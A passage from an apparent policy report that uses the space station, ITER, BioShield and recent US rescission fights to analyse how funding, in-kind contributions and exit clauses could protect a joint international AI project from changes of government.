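NASA prepared in case Russia did not deliver. It adapted the space shuttles to help keep the station in orbit and had the Naval Research Laboratory build a backup control module, which went into storage after the Russian module arrived. NASA also planned its own propulsion system. Its inspector general estimated in 2001 that the system would cost $1.6 billion over its lifetime and judged it not worth the money, and NASA cancelled it. That backup alone would have used up most of the $2 billion that Russia's participation was supposed to save. By the end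 of 2000, NASA had also paid Russia about $800 million, twice the amount first agreed.

Russia was not responsible for all the station's problems. In 2001 NASA revealed another $4.8 billion in extra costs, which it blamed on underestimating how complex the station would be to build and run.

The delays and Russia's economic crisis gave critics new arguments against the station, but the partnership had not made it easier to cancel. After the 1998 vote Roemer said that supporters would have to explain their reliance on a country that needed a $22 billion rescue from the International Monetary Fund. But he conceded that his side might keep losing five or ten votes a year.

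The station also faced a threat from a diplomatic dispute with Russia. In 2000 Congress passed a law to stop Russia and others from helping Iran acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction. It banned station payments to Russia unless the president found that Russia was acting to prevent such transfers. The Congressional Research Service later warned that this could restrict American use of the station, because from April 2006 NASA would have to pay Russia for some crew services. The hope of influencing Russian arms exports had been one reason to bring Russia into the project in 1993, and the failure of that hope could now interrupt it. A joint AI project that admitted a rival power for diplomatic reasons would face the same danger whenever relations worsened.

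The United States invited Russia to join the space station without consulting the older partners, even though this changed a station they were already building equipment for. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the experience had apparently convinced them never again to accept such an unequal arrangement. Adding a partner to satisfy Congress can therefore make existing partners less willing to join the next project.

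### How much protection foreign partners gave

Foreign partners may not explain why the space station, which had them, survived in June 1993 and the super collider, which did not, died. Foreign commitments were themselves partly a result of domestic support. Europe, Japan and Canada joined the station in 1988, when American support for it looked fairly solid, while Japan held back from the collider because support for it was already weakening. Similarly, presidents may choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to keep.

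Foreign money alone probably would not have saved the collider either. Even if other countries had paid the full $1.7 billion, the United States and Texas would still have had to pay more than $9 billion. About 65 House members would have had to change sides. A large Japanese contribution might have impressed some of them, both as a saving and as a sign that the science was worth paying for, but a shift of that size seems unlikely without lower costs or wider benefits at home.

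Members of Congress had an electoral reason to give foreign losses less weight than domestic ones. If the House had ended the station, workers in California and Florida could have voted against their representatives at the next election, while taxpayers in Germany or Japan had no vote. Foreign partners can complain to the president, who has to deal with their governments on other matters and can lobby Congress on their behalf. This protection is indirect and depends on the president valuing the relationship.

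Saving one international project can also endanger others. On the morning of the first station vote, its opponent Dick Zimmer, a New Jersey Republican, told the House that the station's costs had delayed or ended dozens of space programmes (Congressional Record, *House of Representatives*, 1993). His examples included the Earth Observing System, a group of satellites for which Canada, Japan and several European countries were supplying instruments. The day before the vote, a House subcommittee had cut other space programmes to make room for the station, taking $165 million from the shuttle. George Brown, the Democrat who chaired the science committee, denied that the station was taking money from other programmes and argued that Congress was using NASA's budget to pay for housing and veterans. Zimmer was trying to win a vote and probably overstated his case, but partners in a smaller project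 have reason to worry when it shares a budget with a larger one.

The collider's clearer lesson is that partners have the most to offer before construction starts, when they can still influence the design and share the work, and the host's legislature has not yet begun to waver. By the time the Energy Department needed Japan's money to reassure Congress, Japan itself wanted assurance that Congress would keep funding the project. A joint AI project could avoid this problem by settling its members' shares before building the data centre. It would still need support from legislators whose voters benefit from it, and a single large site in one US state would give most members of Congress as little reason to defend it as they had to defend the collider in Texas.

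## ITER: exit, return and unpaid contributions

The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, agreed who would supply what before they began to build, whereas the super collider's sponsors looked for partners after they had designed the machine. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States own and govern ITER together. The United States left the project during the design stage, came back about four years later and has twice written its participation into law. It has never withdrawn from the current agreement, but in several years it has paid much less than its partners expected.

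### What the members pay for

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER will use magnets to confine a ring of hydrogen at more than 150 million degrees, because no solid container could hold it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the main aim is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, although the reactor will not supply electricity.

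The European Union, as host, bears nearly half the cost of construction, and each of the other members about 9%. The American share will rise to 13% once the reactor operates. Members contribute mostly in kind, by buying equipment, usually from their own companies, and shipping it to France. The United States is responsible for 13 systems, including some for cooling, vacuum pumping and fuel. The largest is the central solenoid, a stack of magnets at the core of the machine.

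Members also pay cash to the ITER Organization, which runs the project. The cash covers its staff, nuclear licensing and the assembly of the members' parts, so a member that delivered all its equipment but paid no cash could still delay the project.

A member receives a fixed credit for each system it supplies, whatever the system costs to make. It therefore pays for overruns on its own systems but not on other members'. Agreeing the shares in advance did not fix what each member would spend. In January 2008 the US Energy Department expected the American contribution to cost between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion. By December 2023 its estimate was $6.5 billion.

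### Leaving in 1998 and returning in 2003

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to spend six years designing the reactor together. When that agreement ran out in July 1998, the reactor was expected to cost about $10 billion and no government had committed to building it. Congress had meanwhile cut the American fusion budget by about a third.

The other three partners extended the agreement by three years. The US Energy Department wanted to do the same, but critics objected to spending more on a machine that might never be built. They included James Sensenbrenner, the House science committee chairman, who had bargained with CERN the year before. Congress provided money only to close down the American work. Physics Today dates the US exit to 1999, when that work ended.

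The remaining partners then designed a smaller reactor that would cost roughly half as much. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would join the talks on building it, and presented fusion as a clean and secure source of energy. The cheaper design had weakened the main objection from 1998, and American fusion scientists had recently recommended taking part.

The United States lost little by leaving. It missed the redesign and some influence over it, but it saved several years of payments and returned to a less expensive project. The partners had good reason to take it back, since they were about to divide a very large bill. Its departure had done them little harm because nobody had ordered hardware yet. Robert Aymar, the former ITER head, told Physics Today in 2008 that a default or withdrawal during construction would do far more damage.

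### The laws of 2005 and 2020

Congress set its terms for taking part in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, before negotiators had finished the ITER agreement. The act let the energy secretary negotiate, but only for an agreement that met a list of conditions:

- It had to define the American financial contribution clearly.
- American companies had to make a share of the high-technology parts at least in proportion to that contribution.
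- The United States could not be liable for cost overruns on parts made in other countries.
- American researchers had to receive all the data and a fair share of the experiments.
- The United States needed a role in collective decisions, and the agreement had to describe how the project, or the American part in it, would end.

These conditions protect the United States from its partners, but not vice versa. In particular, they do not commit the United States to contributing any money.

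The act also barred spending on construction until the department had sent Congress the finished agreement and 120 days had passed. Congress could object during that time, but the agreement did not need its approval, as with the later Iran review law. Negotiators initialled the text in May 2006, and the members signed it on 21 November, after the review. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls the result a "Congressional-Executive Hybrid Agreement" and notes that the other six members joined by treaty.

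Congress had therefore authorized the agreement in advance without voting on the final text. In Nyarko's data, agreements made this way tended to end sooner than those Congress approved after the negotiations. ITER is atypical, however, because the 2005 act set detailed terms for this one project, whereas many such agreements rest on old, general laws.

In December 2020 Congress reaffirmed American participation in ITER through the Energy Act of 2020. The law covered operating the reactor as well as building it, and authorized the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science to carry out American responsibilities under the ITER agreement. President Trump signed it in the last weeks of his first term, but in his second he has twice asked Congress to cut the American contribution by more than half.

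### How the 2008 money disappeared

The ITER agreement entered into force on 24 October 2007. The United States defaulted about two months later.

The Energy Department requested $160 million for ITER for fiscal 2008. House and Senate appropriators agreed to the full amount, and Physics Today found that nobody in Congress had objected to the project. But the money was part of President Bush's plan to increase spending on basic research, which became a target in the December dispute over his spending caps. Congress provided about $10.7 million, which remained in the budget only because of an oversight.

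Congress restored some of the money in a supplementary spending law the following summer. The Congressional Research Service puts the total for 2008 at $37 million in 2023 prices, or about $26 million at the time, still only a sixth of the request. Congress provided $180 million for 2009, also in 2023 prices, but the two years together came to less than the department had planned to spend in 2008 alone.

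ITER's director-general, Kaname Ikeda, said the missing American contribution would delay the project only minimally. He had an interest in keeping the United States in the project and reassuring the other members, but he was probably right about the schedule, since site construction did not begin until 2010. ITER has since run many years late for reasons that have little to do with the 2008 cut.

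The harm to the country's reputation may have been greater. John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, spoke of "huge damage" to American credibility. Aymar thought the United States could lose its chance to host the International Linear Collider because of the missed payment. Barry Barish, who led the collider's global design work, thought the ITER cut had hurt the American bid more than the cut to the collider's own research money had. These are the opinions of people who wanted Congress to restore the funding, and nobody has measured the effect.

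Marburger also argued that the cut did not show what Congress wanted, because lawmakers had never voted on a separate energy bill. He expected the next Congress to restore the funding, and it largely did. But even an unintended cut can leave a partner waiting for equipment.

Most protections against a change of government would have been useless here. Two weeks before the United States signed the agreement, American voters elected the Congress that later made the cut, so no election came between the promise and the default. The president and the relevant committees supported ITER, and Physics Today wrote that there was no reason to think either candidate to succeed Bush opposed it. The 2006 election mattered only indirectly, by giving Bush a Congress willing to cut his priorities, even those both parties liked. A law against withdrawal would not have helped either, because the United States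 remained a member throughout.

### Uneven payments after 2009

Between 2007 and 2024, American funding for ITER, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than a fifth from the previous year in 2008, 2011, 2015, 2016 and 2017. In 2017 it was $62 million in 2023 prices, down from $255 million in 2014.

These changes in funding do not closely follow changes of president. Budgets passed under President Obama provided $255 million in one year and $147 million in another. Funding then rose to its highest level, $280 million, in fiscal 2020, under President Trump.

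Disagreement within Congress is part of the explanation. *FY18 Appropriations Bills* (Ambrose 2017) described a "longstanding rift" between the two chambers over ITER. For several years the Senate's appropriators proposed giving the project nothing, while the House's appropriators wanted to keep funding it. Since both chambers must pass the same bill, they settled on sums in between, which kept the United States in the project but left it behind on its contributions. The chambers had taken the opposite positions on the super collider, which the House ended over the Senate's objections.

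### A contribution without cash

American funding has fallen again since 2024. Congress provided $240 million for that year, $200 million for 2025 and $170.7 million for 2026. The administration has requested $77.5 million for 2027, for hardware only.

The Department of Energy says it is reassessing how ITER fits into American fusion strategy. Its *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* had already announced the reassessment a year earlier, and took most of its cut to fusion from ITER. The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious cause, but there are others. In July 2024 the ITER Organization announced that the reactor would not be fully operational until 2039 and would cost another $5.2 billion. Several members, led by the United States, reviewed the new schedule and reported that autumn, before Trump returned to office. Private companies have also raised more than $7 billion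 for fusion, and most of them expect to supply electricity before ITER is fully running, though companies seeking investors have reason to be optimistic about such dates. Still, a government could reasonably ask whether ITER remains the best use of its money.

The department's spending plan separates hardware from cash. The figures below are in millions of dollars and leave out $70 million for early research.

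| | Hardware | Cash to the ITER Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Provided up to fiscal 2025 | 2,426 | 610 |
| Provided for fiscal 2026 | 171 | 0 |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | 78 | 0 |
| Planned for later years | 2,443 | 703 |
| **Total** | **5,117** | **1,313** |

The cash contributions therefore stopped in 2026, a year before the request in which the administration announced there would be none. In 2025 they were $56 million, 28% of the American total. For 2026 the administration asked for $77.5 million and Congress provided more than twice as much, but the department lists all the money Congress provided under hardware.

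Officially, the United States has only postponed the remaining $703 million, but the level of funding now proposed makes that hard to believe. After 2027 the department would still need about $3.1 billion to complete its contribution, which it plans to do by the end of 2039. At $240 million a year, the 2024 level, it would finish roughly on time. At the proposed $77.5 million a year, it would take about 41 years. Even without the $1.36 billion of the total that is held in reserve for overruns, it would take 23 years.

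Congress has resisted the cut so far. In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee recommended $171 million for 2027, slightly more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own energy bill on 12 November.

Neither chamber had finished the year's spending bills by the end of that month. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that a temporary law funded agencies until 11 December and that senators expected another to last until February or March. Such laws generally continue the previous year's level of spending. If Congress extends the deadline that far, the new Democratic majorities, which take over in January, will make the decision on ITER.

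In 2008, Congress failed to fund the US contribution that the president wanted to pay. Now Congress is maintaining the contribution, although the president wants to pay less. Partners need the president and Congress to agree every year, unless Congress provides money for longer periods.

### Whether contracts at home protect a project

ITER's members chose in-kind contributions partly so that their own companies would learn how to build fusion reactors, and partly to protect the project from hostile legislatures. A government that spends its contribution at home gives domestic firms, laboratories and workers an interest in continuing the project. The same "industrial return" probably did most to save the space station in 1993.

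Hardware accounts for 79% of planned American spending on ITER, and cash for 20%. By December 2023 the American project had directed more than $900 million to industry and more than $500 million to Energy Department laboratories, with contracts or grants in 46 states and the District of Columbia. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee manages the work, with help from laboratories in South Carolina and New Jersey. General Atomics, a California company, makes the central solenoid's magnets.

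The $900 million reached 46 states, but the sums were too small to provide strong political protection. Averaged over those states and the 17 years from 2007 to 2023, it comes to a little over $1 million per state per year, and few members of Congress would notice losing that. By comparison, the contracts for the space station were worth more than $6 billion in California alone.

Senators Lamar Alexander of Tennessee and Dianne Feinstein of California led the attempt to stop paying for ITER in the 2010s, although the uneven spread of ITER money gave their states the most reason to defend it. They were the senior Republican and Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the energy budget. They thought the country had better uses for the money, and both states had other federal laboratories that could benefit from it. Senators can give up one project without abandoning their voters when their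 state receives many kinds of research funding.

ITER's contracts also compete with other American fusion work for the same budget. The project took about 30% of American fusion spending from 2020 to 2023, and together with two domestic facilities it took about 70%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. University researchers and private fusion companies share the rest. The 2027 request would cut ITER's funding by $93 million and add $43 million to the rest of the fusion programme, including $35 million more for partnerships with companies. American fusion companies, which might have supported ITER, therefore now have a financial interest in a smaller American contribution to it.

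The administration stopped the cash contributions but kept some of the hardware contributions, which is the best evidence that industrial return helps protect a member's support. Cash pays for staff and assembly work in France, so stopping it doesn't close a factory in any American district. The department defends ITER partly as a way to build an American supply chain for fusion.

This evidence has limits. The department had already signed contracts for much of the equipment, and breaking them would have cost money and left parts half-finished. Hardware skills are also useful to a government that wants its own fusion industry, even if no voter complains. And because no cash funding was left to cut, the whole of the proposed 55% cut for 2027 would fall on hardware.

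The House committee's decision to reject that cut is weak evidence of particular support for ITER, because the committee turned down most of the administration's cuts to science. It recommended $800 million for biological and environmental research, for which the administration had requested $396 million, and raised the Office of Science's overall budget by about 3%. An amendment to take $1.4 billion from the office failed in committee, according to the FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. ITER did about as well as research done entirely in the United States. The domestic contracts may explain why a project in France did that well, but they do not appear to have given it any special protection.

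Industrial return therefore seems to affect which part of its contribution a reluctant government cuts first more than whether it cuts at all. This can be bad for the partners, who may receive magnets and pumps from a member that no longer helps pay the people who install them.

### What dividing the work costs

ITER's members often wanted to learn the same skills, so they split the work on single components. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for one set of magnets. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the hot gas. Each supplier had to set up its own production line and pass its own tests, although one or two suppliers could have made everything more cheaply.

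The parts must then fit together. In 2022 the ITER Organization announced that it would have to repair sectors of the vessel because their edges did not match closely enough to weld. A single manufacturer might have made the same mistake, but the organization could not simply order a contractor to correct it, because the members hold the contracts with the factories.

The Congressional Research Service lists the division of components among partners as one cause of ITER's delays, along with poor management, the pandemic and the difficulty of building something new. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay each caused. Some of it plainly had causes other than the division of components. Changing the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten added about $1 billion, and the members would have faced that choice under any procurement system.

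One advantage of duplicated suppliers is that a member's default does less damage. If South Korea stopped making vessel sectors, a European firm would already know how to make them. Only the United States makes the magnet modules for ITER's central solenoid, so an American default on them would have been much more serious. That danger has mostly passed. By the end of fiscal 2025, the United States had delivered five of the seven modules, which include one spare, and it planned to send the last two in 2026. The partners still depend on future American budgets for the rest of the American equipment, including the system that recovers unburned fuel from the exhaust.

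A joint AI project could divide its work in the same way, with one member supplying chips, another electrical equipment and a third the cooling. It would have less time than ITER to recover from a late delivery, because while a magnet is still usable after three years in a warehouse, AI chips would lose much of their value.

Delay also weakens the political protection that in-kind contributions are supposed to provide. Under the original schedule, ITER's members would have finished construction in 2016, after about ten annual American budgets and two presidential elections. The United States now expects to keep contributing to construction until fiscal 2040, for a total of 34 budgets and eight presidential elections.

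## Multiyear appropriations and how they are taken back

The United States expects to need 34 annual budgets to finish paying for ITER's construction. A joint AI project could avoid most annual funding votes if Congress provided several years of money at once, as it has done for medicines, clean energy and infrastructure. But a later Congress can cancel uncommitted money, and President Trump has found ways to stop some of it without Congress. The risk of losing the money falls as it moves closer to the people who will finally spend it.

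### From promise to payment

Suppose Congress authorizes $2 billion for a joint AI data centre. A new Congress can still decline to provide any money, so there is nothing to cancel. Congress then appropriates the full $2 billion, and the Energy Department signs contracts for $1.2 billion of chips and construction. The contracts "obligate" that money, so the government now has a legal duty to pay. By the time a new government takes office, suppliers have delivered and been paid for $500 million of the work.

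| Part of the $2 billion | What a new Congress can do | What a new president can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million, appropriated but not obligated | Cancel it, or move it to another programme | Withhold it for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel it, and perhaps let it expire |
| $700 million, obligated but not paid | Stop the spending, though the government may owe damages | End the contracts and pay the cost of stopping |
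| $500 million, paid | Very little | Very little, unless the recipient has not spent it |

Contracts give less protection than they seem to, because federal contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience. It then owes suppliers for the work they have done and the cost of winding up, but not for the profit they expected on the rest. If suppliers had done another $200 million of work and winding up cost $50 million, the new president could avoid spending $450 million of the $700 million. The suppliers would receive what they were owed, but the partner states would be left with a half-built data centre.

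### Money that lasts longer than a year

An annual appropriation gives an agency one fiscal year to obligate the money, and a multiyear appropriation gives it a longer fixed period. Agencies then have five more years to pay the resulting bills. A no-year appropriation stays available until the agency has spent it. Congress passes an advance appropriation now for a later year.

These differences affect how much a new government can take back. With a multiyear appropriation of $2 billion, the department could sign contracts for the whole amount in the first month. If Congress instead made advance appropriations of $400 million for each of five years, the department would have to wait for each instalment, and a later Congress could cancel those still to come.

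The department could not get around this by signing contracts for all five years at the start. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided, unless another law allows it, and knowingly breaking the rule is a crime. Nineteenth-century agencies had often spent a year's money in a few months and then left Congress with debts it felt bound to pay. The law protects Congress from such pressure, but it also stops a willing administration from committing future years' money to its partners.

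American negotiators therefore usually make international promises "subject to the availability of appropriated funds". The 1998 space station agreement applied this condition to every partner, and each promised only its best efforts to obtain the money. If Congress refuses to pay, a partner probably cannot claim that the United States has broken the agreement. The clause is a weaker excuse when Congress has provided the money and the president withholds it, because the funds are then available.

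### What happened to a ten-year fund

In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield, a programme to buy vaccines and treatments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The federal government was almost the only likely customer, so companies had little reason to develop these products unless they believed it would still be buying years later. Congress provided $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The health department could sign contracts up to eight years before delivery, a limit later extended to ten.

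Later Congresses took back $2.291 billion, or 41% of the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. They cancelled only $25 million of this outright. They moved $1.825 billion to developing medicines that were not yet ready for a purchase contract, $304 million to basic research and $137 million to preparing for pandemic flu.

All the transfers came in the budgets for 2009 to 2013. By then the fund had a large unspent balance, partly because its first and biggest contract had failed. In 2004 the department had agreed to pay VaxGen $879 million for an anthrax vaccine, but it ended the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone. Over the decade the department obligated an average of $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million Congress had planned.

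The transfers began in early 2009, when Democrats had just taken the presidency and already controlled Congress, but more than half the money moved after Republicans won the House in 2010. A change of government therefore does not fully explain them, since both parties evidently found the balance useful.

Most of the diverted money still went to medicines against the same threats, so the public may have lost little. A company with a vaccine ready to sell lost more, because the guaranteed market had shrunk. Partners in a joint AI project could lose in the same way if Congress moved their money to American laboratories working on similar problems.

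The fund did protect the contracts that the department signed. About $3.3 billion went to buying medicines, and Congress's transfers came out of the uncommitted balance. Even after its losses, the fund supported more purchases per year than the $255 million that Congress provided for 2014, when it returned to annual appropriations. However, this compares the fund with only one year, and President Obama had requested only $250 million. Drug developers wanted another long-term fund because it helped them raise capital. The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer fund might also tempt future Congresses to take more from it, and suggested two or three years as a possible compromise.

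### Cancellations by Congress in 2025

Congress kept most of BioShield's money in the same field, but in 2025 it cancelled other funding because the new government opposed its purpose. On 4 July Trump signed a tax and spending law that took back uncommitted money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's main climate law. Some Energy Department programmes could otherwise have used that money as late as fiscal 2027.

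On 24 July Trump signed a second law, which cancelled about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid. He was the first president since 1992 to get a cancellation through Congress using the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The Act limits Senate debate on such bills, so a bare majority can pass them, whereas ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes. This is a serious weakness in any bipartisan funding deal, because one party can cancel money that it needed the other party's votes to provide.

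In April 2026 Trump asked Congress to cancel $15.2 billion in advance appropriations that the 2021 infrastructure law had made to the Energy Department. He also wanted to move another $4.7 billion to new purposes, including $1.2 billion for an office of artificial intelligence and quantum computing. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House Appropriations Committee left out the transfers. The committee's energy bill contained only about $4 billion in cancellations and offsets of all kinds, so it cannot have accepted the full $15.2 billion cancellation either. Congress had not finished the bill by the end of November.

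### Pocket rescissions and the missing plaintiff

In September 2025, Trump withheld foreign aid that Congress had provided in 2024, under Biden, and let it expire. Because the money could be spent over a long period, a large amount was still unspent and the new president could stop it. His request to cancel $4.9 billion covered $3.2 billion for development programmes, $900 million in contributions to the United Nations and other international bodies, and $326 million for peacekeeping, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025).

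The contributions to international bodies are the closest parallel to a joint AI project, and they had the least protection. Roll Call (2025) noted that the lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court did not cover these contributions, worth $900 million. Aid organizations that hoped to receive grants had brought that suit over the other $4 billion.

GAO and the White House disagree about the 1974 Act's 45-day limit. GAO says it requires the president to release the funds while agencies still have time to use them. The White House budget office replies that the Act gives him the full 45 days, even if the money expires in the meantime. It points out that the Act forbids temporary delays from running into the next fiscal year, but its part on cancellations has no such limit. GAO answers that this reading would let the president repeal a spending law alone, which the Supreme Court refused to allow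 when it struck down the line-item veto in 1998.

Even if GAO is right, it is unclear who could enforce the law in time. On 28 August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that private groups could not sue under the 1974 Act, because Congress had given the job of suing to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. Trump sent his request to Congress within hours of the ruling. The Comptroller General must report to Congress and then wait 25 days before suing. GAO sent Congress its review on 12 September. Even if that review had counted as the required report, the wait would have ended on 7 October, a week after the money expired.

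The aid groups tried to sue under the spending law. The government had told the appeals court in August that such suits were possible, but it argued the opposite at the Supreme Court, as Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in dissent. The majority provisionally accepted the new argument. Kagan wrote that the expiring money would now never reach its intended recipients.

According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), Trump repeated the manoeuvre on 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed GAO's objections as partisan. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also considered the manoeuvre illegal. But Republican leaders had earlier refused to ban cancellation requests in the last three months of the fiscal year, according to a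 Politico report quoted in Executive Watch's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026). The Democratic majorities that take over in January could try to add such a ban to a spending bill that Trump needs.

Congress could also use no-year money, which does not expire. If the president proposed cancelling it, he would have to release it after 45 days and could not propose cancelling the same funds again. He could still delay spending it in less formal ways. In June 2026, *A Huge Grab of Power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reported that the budget office had labelled global health and humanitarian money "unallocated", so that agencies needed its approval to spend it. Officials had made little or no effort to spend $524 million that Congress had set aside for family planning.

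### The climate money held at Citibank

Money that has already left the Treasury should be much safer. The best recent test is $20 billion in grants funded by the Inflation Reduction Act. Under Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded the grants to eight organizations to finance clean energy projects and paid the money into Citibank accounts from which the recipients could draw.

On 11 March 2025 Trump's EPA announced that it was ending the grants, alleging mismanagement and possible fraud. The recipients sued. District judge Tanya Chutkan found that the agency had produced no evidence of fraud when asked, and in April she barred it from ending the grants. An appeals panel overturned her order in September by two votes to one, but the full appeals court restored it on 4 August 2026.

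In the D.C. Circuit's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), six of the ten judges held that the agency had probably broken the law by trying to take back money already in the recipients' accounts because it disagreed with the programme. The judges split five to five on the rest of the order, which therefore stayed in force.

The law of July 2025 cancelled only the programme's unobligated money, which did not include the Citibank grants, but it also repealed the section that had created the programme. Five judges thought the repeal probably did not affect grants already paid. Four thought the agency could probably now end the grants without violating the repealed section. One of the four, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, would have sided with the recipients on the terminations without the repeal. A later Congress may therefore be able to weaken a recipient's legal position even after the money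 has been paid.

The recipients won, but the money stayed frozen. They agreed to leave it frozen while the government sought an ordinary appeal to the Supreme Court, to avoid an emergency appeal that might have gone against them. The freeze could last until summer 2027 if the justices take the case (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket*). The government filed its appeal in November 2026, with $16 billion at stake, and by 19 November the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*).

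The government argues that this is a contract dispute, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but cannot order an agency to keep a programme going. The Supreme Court has recently sided with the administration over cancelled health research and teacher training grants, so the argument has a fair chance. Partners in an AI project who won in the claims court might receive compensation years after they needed the chips.

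The Citibank accounts were vulnerable because Citibank was acting as the government's own financial agent, as Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* explains, and because most of the money was still there when the new president took office. An American president would have found it harder to freeze money a joint project held in its own account at a foreign bank, and could not have frozen money the project had already spent on chips.

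### The European Union's seven-year budget

Albrecht Wagner, the German laboratory director, rejected annual budgeting as an excuse for American defaults. He told Physics Today in 2008 that Germany and other countries also allocate money every year or two. The European Union does too, but within limits it sets for seven years at a time.

The EU's current long-term budget framework covers 2021 to 2027 and allows about €1.2 trillion of spending. It caps spending in each broad area and separately caps spending on ITER at €5 billion in 2018 prices. The EU's governments must agree unanimously to adopt or change the framework, and the European Parliament must consent. If they cannot agree on a new framework in time, the limits for the final year of the old one continue to apply.

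This protects ITER considerably from an election in any single member state. A new French or Polish government could not reduce the EU's contribution by cutting its national budget, because EU law obliges it to pay its share of the EU budget. It would also need every other government's agreement to lower the limit.

The limits are maximums, however, so the Parliament and the governments can still provide less in an annual budget. They can also reopen the framework, as they did in 2024, when they added money for Ukraine and took about €2.1 billion from the EU's main research programme. That revision required unanimity among the governments, and Hungary blocked it for several weeks. Unanimity therefore makes it hard for one hostile government to cut a project, but lets it delay extra money if the project's costs rise.

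The most useful part of this system is that EU governments have agreed by treaty to be bound by a joint budget that none of them can change alone. Congress could not copy this, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

### Paying into a project account early

A willing government could instead pay several years of contributions into the project's account before the next election. Federal law generally forbids paying for goods and services before the government receives them, so Congress would have to authorize this expressly.

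The direct cost of paying in advance would be modest. If a member owes $400 million at the start of each of five years, paying the whole $2 billion on the first day costs about $148 million more in present value at 4% interest, and the project could earn much of that back by investing the unspent balance.

The loss of control is a bigger problem. If the project fails after two years, a member that pays annually has spent $800 million and can stop. A member that paid everything at the start depends on the project to return the other $1.2 billion. Managers who already have the money also have less reason to admit delays or accept reforms. In 2008, Barry Barish, who led the linear collider's design work, defended short American budget cycles because they let lawmakers respond quickly to new developments. Early payment would remove that flexibility. It also raises a democratic objection, because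 voters could elect a government that opposed the project and find the money gone.

BioShield shows the value of holding money back. Its contracts could pay up to half the price as a company reached development milestones, with the rest due on delivery. When VaxGen failed, it kept only about $2 million of its $879 million contract. If the government had paid in full at the start, it would have had to recover the money from a company whose main product did not work.

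Members could combine the two approaches by paying early into an account that releases money only as the project meets agreed milestones, and returns the rest if it fails. If each member could decide for itself whether the project had met a milestone, a new government could declare a failure and take its money back, much as the EPA cited doubts about oversight when it tried to end the climate grants. A joint decision by the members, or a decision by an outside auditor, would be harder to abuse.

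Paying one or two years ahead, rather than five, would limit the possible loss and still give partners time to find other money if an election brought in a hostile government. It would not protect contributions that a government cannot provide in advance, such as export licences and the continued work of its staff.

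## Notice periods, minimum terms, renewal dates and exit payments

An agreement's exit clause determines how soon a new government can leave and what it owes when it does. A well-chosen clause can stop a government from completing an exit before the next election, though it cannot stop the government from defaulting on its obligations.

### Calculating an exit date

The earliest exit date is one notice period after the end of the minimum term or the day the government gives notice, whichever is later.

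Suppose a joint AI project takes effect on 1 July 2028, with a three-year minimum term and a one-year notice period. An American president who opposes the project and takes office on 20 January 2029 cannot give notice until 1 July 2031. US membership then ends on 1 July 2032 at the earliest, more than six months before the president's term does. With a two-year notice period, membership would last until at least July 2033, and a new president taking office that January could cancel the exit.

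The table below shows how many years after inauguration an exit would take effect if the president gave notice on the first permitted day. Only exits that take less than four years fit within one term.

| Minimum term left at inauguration | One-year notice | Two-year notice | Three-year notice | Four-year notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Two years | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
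| Three years | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A notice period applies to every government, including those that take office after the minimum term has expired. In the example, the minimum term would already be over when a new president took office in January 2033, and that president could withdraw the country from the project by January 2035, even with two years' notice. A notice period of at least four years would outlast any single presidential term, but it would not stop a president who won re-election or whose successor also wanted to leave.

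A few extra months of notice can determine whether a country is still a member when its government changes. The first American exit from the Paris Agreement took effect 77 days before President Trump's first term ended. If the agreement had required 15 months' notice instead of 12, the United States would still have been a member when President Biden took office.

A minimum term that starts when an agreement takes effect gives partners no protection before then, and the wait can last years. The space station's partners signed their current agreement in January 1998, but it took effect for the United States and Russia only in March 2001, and for European members such as Spain and Sweden in June 2005, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A government that has signed can still decide not to ratify. Britain signed in 1998, and the database lists no British ratification.

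### Revoking a notice

A long notice period is useful mainly because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a government revoke its notice before the exit takes effect. Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and Biden rescinded it before the required year had passed. Trump gave notice again two days after returning to office in 2025, so the one-year period ended with three years of his term left.

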